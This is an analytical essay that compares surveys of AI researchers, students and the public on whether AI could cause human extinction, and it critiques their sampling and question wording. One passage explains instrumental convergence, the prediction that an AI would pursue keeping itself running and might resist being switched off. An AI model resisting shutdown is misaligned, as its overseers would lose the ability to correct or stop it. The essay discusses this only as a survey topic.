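Of the 3,718 people who answered the question about their biggest worry, 3.4 percent (about 126) named existential risk. Malicious use was the most common answer at 10.6 percent, followed by misuse, misinformation and jobs. Another 4.0 percent wrote about alignment and control, or whether AI systems will share human values and stay under human direction. Smaller groups wrote about superintelligent systems (2.0 percent), unspecified safety fears (1.6 percent) and human disempowerment (1.0 percent). Because one answer could count towards up to three categories, the share who named anything close to extinction or loss of control was at most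 12 percent, the sum of these percentages excluding the more common worries. Ananya Karanam, who did most of the sorting, wrote for Responsible AI UK that the 3 percent figure "doesn’t tell the full story", partly because more people had written about control.

The figure is a poor measure of dismissal whichever categories it includes. Suppose a machine learning lecturer thinks there is a 10 percent chance that AI will kill everyone within 50 years, and also knows that criminals are already using AI to imitate people's voices. Asked for one worry, she may well name the voice imitation because that harm is certain and immediate. She would then be counted among the 97 percent who supposedly don't fear extinction. A colleague who puts the chance of extinction at 1 percent might name it anyway because nothing else would be as bad. The Argument's poll of American voters showed the same mismatch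 between believing in the danger and giving it priority.

O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers tend to see AI as "normal technology" rather than as potential superintelligence, but their own survey makes this doubtful. When they asked whether artificial general intelligence (AGI) is inevitable, 51 percent agreed and 24 percent disagreed. They didn't define AGI, so some of the 51 percent may have had something modest in mind, but a majority is still surprising if researchers tend to see AI as normal technology.

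The survey has more information about hype, which 5.1 percent of respondents named as their biggest worry. The share was 10 percent among researchers who didn't think AGI was inevitable and 2 percent among those who did. The category covers exaggerated claims of every kind, but in one typical answer a researcher complained that people see AI as evil, "as if we lived in a sci-fi movie". Another researcher, who worried about malicious use, wrote that a Skynet-like scenario was not the problem. So some AI researchers do see extinction warnings as science fiction, but the team didn't count how many.

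Worry about hype was less common among researchers in universities (4 percent) than among those in companies (7 percent), the opposite of what we would expect if academics were especially prone to reading extinction warnings as marketing hype. Researchers in companies were also more likely to agree that the public worries too much about AI's risks. Existential risk was about equally rare as a top worry in both groups.

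The popular claim is a comparison, but the team reports no answers from the general public to the same open question. It could compare the two groups' views on the overall balance of AI's risks and benefits. Nine percent of researchers thought the risks outweigh the benefits, compared with 28 percent of the British public in a 2023 government survey. That fits the idea that experts are more relaxed about AI, but neither question mentioned extinction.

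### Asking AI researchers for a probability

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports an earlier survey in which a direct question got a very different answer. In October 2023, about eight months before the London survey, the research group AI Impacts wrote to everyone it could reach who had published the previous year in any of six leading AI conferences and journals. It offered each participant $50, and 2,778 of the 18,459 people with working addresses, or 15 percent, took part.

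The researchers split the sample at random between three versions of the question about extinction.

| What the question asked people to put a probability on | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causing the same outcome | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
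| Future AI advances causing the same outcome within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The means are far above the medians because a minority gave very high figures. Depending on the version of the question, between 41 and 51 percent of researchers put the chance at 10 percent or more. All respondents also divided 100 percent among five possible long-run outcomes of AI that outperforms people at every task, and 58 percent assigned at least 5 percent to an "extremely bad" outcome such as human extinction.

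If the two surveys reached people with similar views, at least four in five of the researchers who gave that outcome a 5 percent chance or more would have named a different worry in the London survey. The surveys measure different things, so their results don't conflict.

These figures overstate belief in extinction warnings in one respect, because "disempowerment" includes futures in which people survive but machines run the world. Someone who thinks extinction impossible could still answer 20 percent. The second version of the question describes a narrower event than the first, since loss of control is only one way that AI could end or subjugate humanity, yet it drew a higher average. The difference is about 2.7 standard errors, so it is unlikely to be chance. YouGov found a similar pattern when more people worried about nuclear war ending humanity than about humanity ending for any reason.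 The difference suggests that even experts don't answer such questions by calculation.

The 2023 survey supports one part of the popular story. Of the researchers asked how far people's concerns about future AI risks come from misunderstanding AI research, 44 percent said "to a large extent" and 11 percent said "almost entirely". But 58 percent of researchers gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5 percent chance, so at least an eighth must hold both views. They presumably believe that the public is frightened for the wrong reasons.

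University researchers were no more dismissive than the rest in this survey either. The median probability of extinction or disempowerment was 5 percent in both academia and industry. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh has suggested that believers in rapid progress have moved to companies while sceptics have stayed in universities, which would make the median lower in academia. Because many people answer with round numbers, the medians could hide a small difference, and more believers may have moved since 2023.

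### Objections to the 2023 survey

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported criticisms of the survey. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association of AI researchers, declined to take part after reading the questions. He objected that many came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective" and that some required respondents to assume machines will one day outperform humans at everything. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam regretted taking part because the survey asked about extinction without specifying how it would happen. Others objected to its funding from Open Philanthropy, which backs effective altruism, a movement that regards AI as one of the main threats to humanity's survival.

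Dietterich is right that the question about five outcomes contains that assumption. The three questions in the table don't, and their medians are as high or higher, so the assumption can't be producing the result. Van Erven's complaint is harder to answer, because the questions don't specify a mechanism and so nobody knows what a respondent who wrote 5 percent was imagining. The CAIS sentence has the same problem.

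Other sceptics may have refused the survey, as Dietterich did. Katja Grace, who leads it, replied in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", that about 95 percent of people who answered anything reached the end, and that only around 15 percent of those who looked at the questions left without answering. In the worst case, everyone who looked and left would have put the chance of an extremely bad outcome below 5 percent. Including them would lower the share who put it at 5 percent or more from 58 to 49 percent, and the median to just under 5 percent. Most of the others who ignored the email had little way of knowing that extinction would come up, unless they recognised the organisers.

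Grace also points out that the median estimate is still 5 percent among people who had thought little or not at all about the effects of smarter-than-human machines, who are unlikely to be activists. In the peer-reviewed version of the paper, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report that most groups responded at similar rates. She says money for such work is easy to find, so she has little reason to please anyone. That is her judgement of her own incentives, and readers can give more weight to the published questions and the checks on who replied.

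The researchers themselves raise the most serious weakness. They cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the question was asked. According to *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025), an online post about what appears to be the same experiment, the median was 5 percent when people answered with a percentage and 1 in 15 million when they answered with odds and saw examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning.

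So the answer format alone could determine whether graduates appear to believe the warnings or dismiss them. Many people who type "5" may only mean "small but not nothing", and this may partly explain the 5 percent from AI researchers. Grace and colleagues think their respondents' training would protect them from this to some extent. They also note that people who had thought more about the question gave higher numbers, with a median of 9 percent against 5 for those who had thought little. A table in the paper's 2024 version makes this difference look much larger, with 71 percent of those who had thought more giving an extremely bad outcome more than a 10 percent chance. The table must contain an error, because the same paper gives that group's median for the same outcome as 5 percent.

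People interpret even honest, careful estimates differently. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), written after the warnings of September 2026, explains that people inside an AI company can use a 10 percent chance of doom as shorthand for enormous uncertainty, while outsiders hear it as they would a 10 percent chance of a plane crashing. The survey predates those warnings and the incidents of 2026, but researchers' estimates of extinction may not have changed much since. Between 2022 and 2023, a period that included ChatGPT's release, researchers moved their forecast for machines that outperform people at every task 13 years earlier, but their median estimates of extinction did not change.

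### Does doubt come from not knowing the arguments?

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) sent a survey to 1,090 people, most of them with papers at NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences. About 10 percent replied. Of the 111 participants, 66 percent were academics, 16 percent worked in industry and 9 percent were AI safety researchers, most of whom Field had met through a fellowship in Cambridge.

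Participants rated their familiarity with four ideas from AI safety. One was instrumental convergence, the prediction that an intelligent system will pursue certain subgoals, such as keeping itself running, whatever its final goal. This idea underlies the worry that a machine might resist being switched off. Sixty-three percent of participants, and 70 percent of academics, had never heard of it or had only heard the name. Participants who knew it better were less likely to say that catastrophic risks are overstated. The pattern was clearer for scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise systems more capable than themselves. Among those who knew that idea, 15 percent agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41 percent of the rest.

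Field suggests that scepticism may come more from not knowing the research than from rejecting it, and that experts may have met only a caricature of the argument that resembles the Terminator films. That would help explain why some dismiss the warnings as science fiction. But the causation could easily run the other way, because researchers who think the subject is silly are less likely to read about ideas such as instrumental convergence than those who are frightened by it. Grace and colleagues make the same point about their own finding.

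Field reports a correlation of −0.23 between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that catastrophic risks are overstated, but eight or ten safety researchers could account for all of it. They know the vocabulary because of their work, and they are worried about the risks, which is often why they took the job. On a scale from 1 to 5, they averaged 1.6 for the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated, against roughly 3.3 for everyone else. That difference produces a correlation of about −0.42 between being a safety researcher and thinking the risks overstated. If being a safety researcher has a correlation of 0.55 with knowing about instrumental convergence, which is plausible, multiplying the two gives −0.23. Among ordinary academics and engineers, familiarity with the idea might therefore make no difference. Field could check by leaving the safety researchers out.

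Field's survey also included an experiment, which is the right way to separate the two explanations. Each participant read one of four short texts, assigned at random. Three warned about AI or other technologies, and the fourth was a magazine article about AI that mentioned no such danger. Concern rose slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance. Only 87 people reached this part of the survey, about 22 per text, and five minutes of reading is a weak substitute for knowing a field. The result doesn't support Field's explanation, but it is only weak evidence against it.

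The survey is most helpful on the reasons experts give for doubting extinction risk. Field drew its nine statements from interviews with 42 AI experts about the standard arguments for that risk, using a language model to pick out the most common objections. They include the claims that AGI is too far away to worry about (42 percent agreed), that future AIs will be tools without goals of their own (37 percent) and that people can always turn them off (35 percent). Members of the public gave Rethink Priorities much the same reasons in less technical language. None of the nine statements mentions films or marketing. The interviews date from 2022, before companies began issuing public warnings, so new interviews might well produce the marketing objection.

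When Field asked for the top misconception about catastrophic risk, one participant named the idea that AGI would become conscious and "try to eliminate humans like many movies". Another said the real danger was evil corporations. Field published only a selection of these comments, so they don't show how common each view was. Participants who thought the risks were exaggerated didn't necessarily dismiss them. Forty-three percent agreed that catastrophic risks are generally overstated, while 77 percent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about them, so at least a fifth of the sample agreed with both.

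### Academics in other fields

All three surveys found their participants mainly through AI papers, so they don't show what historians, sociologists or literary scholars think, and these are the academics the popular claim seems to be about. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, complained to Scientific American that Grace's survey had left out the conferences on AI and ethics, where many of the industry's academic critics publish. The London survey included some social scientists who study AI but doesn't report their answers separately.

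A list of published critics shows that some academics outside computer science reject extinction warnings, but not how many. Bender, Hanna, Calo and Serazio all come from such fields and have written about AI hype. Academics who find the warnings reasonable, or have never thought about them, have little reason to write an article, and magazines publish people with a case to make. The list would therefore look much the same whether 5 percent or 80 percent of the critics' colleagues agreed with them. The professors' signatures on the CAIS statement have the same problem, since they come only from people who support it.

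Small panels of experts are also poor evidence of what experts in general think. The Conversation's *Does AI pose an existential risk?* asked five experts, and three said no. Even if the editors had chosen the five at random from all the world's experts, that result would be compatible with anywhere from 15 to 95 percent of experts saying no.

Müller and Bostrom's *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, an earlier survey from 2012 and 2013, came a little closer to the humanities by including people from a conference on the philosophy of AI alongside technical researchers. But philosophers who attend such a conference already think the subject deserves their time. Müller and Bostrom also told the most-cited AI researchers, when inviting them, that their answers would feed into Bostrom's book *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*. That gave anyone who thought the dangers were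 nonsense a good reason not to respond, so Grace's vaguer invitation is a better model.

A proper survey of academics would draw its sample from staff lists, not from publications about AI, and its invitation wouldn't mention AI. It would ask the same two questions as a national poll, one about AI and one about nuclear war. It would also need a comparison group of people with postgraduate degrees who work outside academia, because a difference between professors and the public might only reflect their schooling. With 400 people in each group, the margin of error on the difference between the groups would be about 7 points. At response rates of 4 to 15 percent, finding 400 academics would take roughly 2,700 to 10,000 emails, which is well within what the London team managed without paying anyone.

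### Students at Harvard

The most striking figure in favour of the popular claim comes from students. In a 2024 Harvard Undergraduate Association survey of 273 undergraduates, about 40 percent agreed with the CAIS sentence, according to Kestin and Soares. In a YouGov poll of 1,001 American voters in July 2023, 70 percent did. The 30-point gap is about nine standard errors, too large to be explained by sampling error.

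Other things might explain the 30-point gap between the Harvard and national samples. Rethink Priorities had put national agreement at 59 percent only a month before YouGov's 70, so the way a pollster asks can shift the result by about 11 points. The two samples were also taken a year apart, and Kestin and Soares don't say how the students' association found its 273 people or whether it let them answer "neutral". If many chose that, indifference could account for most of the gap. Age doesn't look like the explanation, because young adults were more worried about extinction than older ones in YouGov's polls. Harvard students may still have been less supportive of the sentence than the country was, so the survey is worth repeating with a larger sample and a published questionnaire.

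Even then, it would be weak evidence about graduates in general, because most of them did not attend this very selective university. Undergraduates also don't have degrees yet, so a pollster would usually count all 273 as people without one. Some of the students may have objected only to the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war.

At Soares's book talk on 11 March 2026, 93 percent of the audience agreed with that sentence before he spoke, 53 points more than in the earlier group at the same university. Two years of progress in AI may account for some of the gap, but the obvious difference is that the second group had chosen to attend a talk about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The organisers had advertised the talk to a bookshop's mailing list as well as to Harvard's staff and students, and more than two-thirds of the audience had no connection with a university.

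The audience's initial estimates of the danger were also very high. The median answer was a 40 to 60 percent chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment, ten times the figure from AI researchers in 2023. But the audience was told to assume that companies would develop AI largely unimpeded and chose from seven ranges, while Grace's respondents were not given that assumption and typed a number.

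Soares spoke for 13 minutes, Greg Kestin questioned him for 35, and the audience had another 13. Kestin's questions included objections he had gathered from colleagues. Afterwards the median answer was 60 to 80 percent. The average, using the midpoint of each range, rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Most people (54 of 89) didn't change their answer, and 29 of the 35 who did raised it. How far people's answers moved depended on how much they had already heard.

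| Knowledge of the subject beforehand | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Before the talk, people who knew the subject well gave similar estimates to newcomers. In Field's and Grace's surveys, by contrast, people more familiar with the subject were more concerned. The results probably differ because nearly everyone who came to this event was already interested in the danger. The groups differed only after the talk. Newcomers had more to learn from an hour of argument, since people who had read the book or its critics had mostly heard it before.

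The size of the change is uncertain. The ranges were 5 to 20 points wide, so a shift of a point or two could have moved someone a whole category. About 180 people attended, and only half completed both surveys. Forty completed only the first, and if they included people who left unimpressed, the true average shift was smaller. One of the paper's two authors also gave the talk. The second survey came at the end of the same evening, so nobody knows whether the newcomers still held their new estimates a month later.
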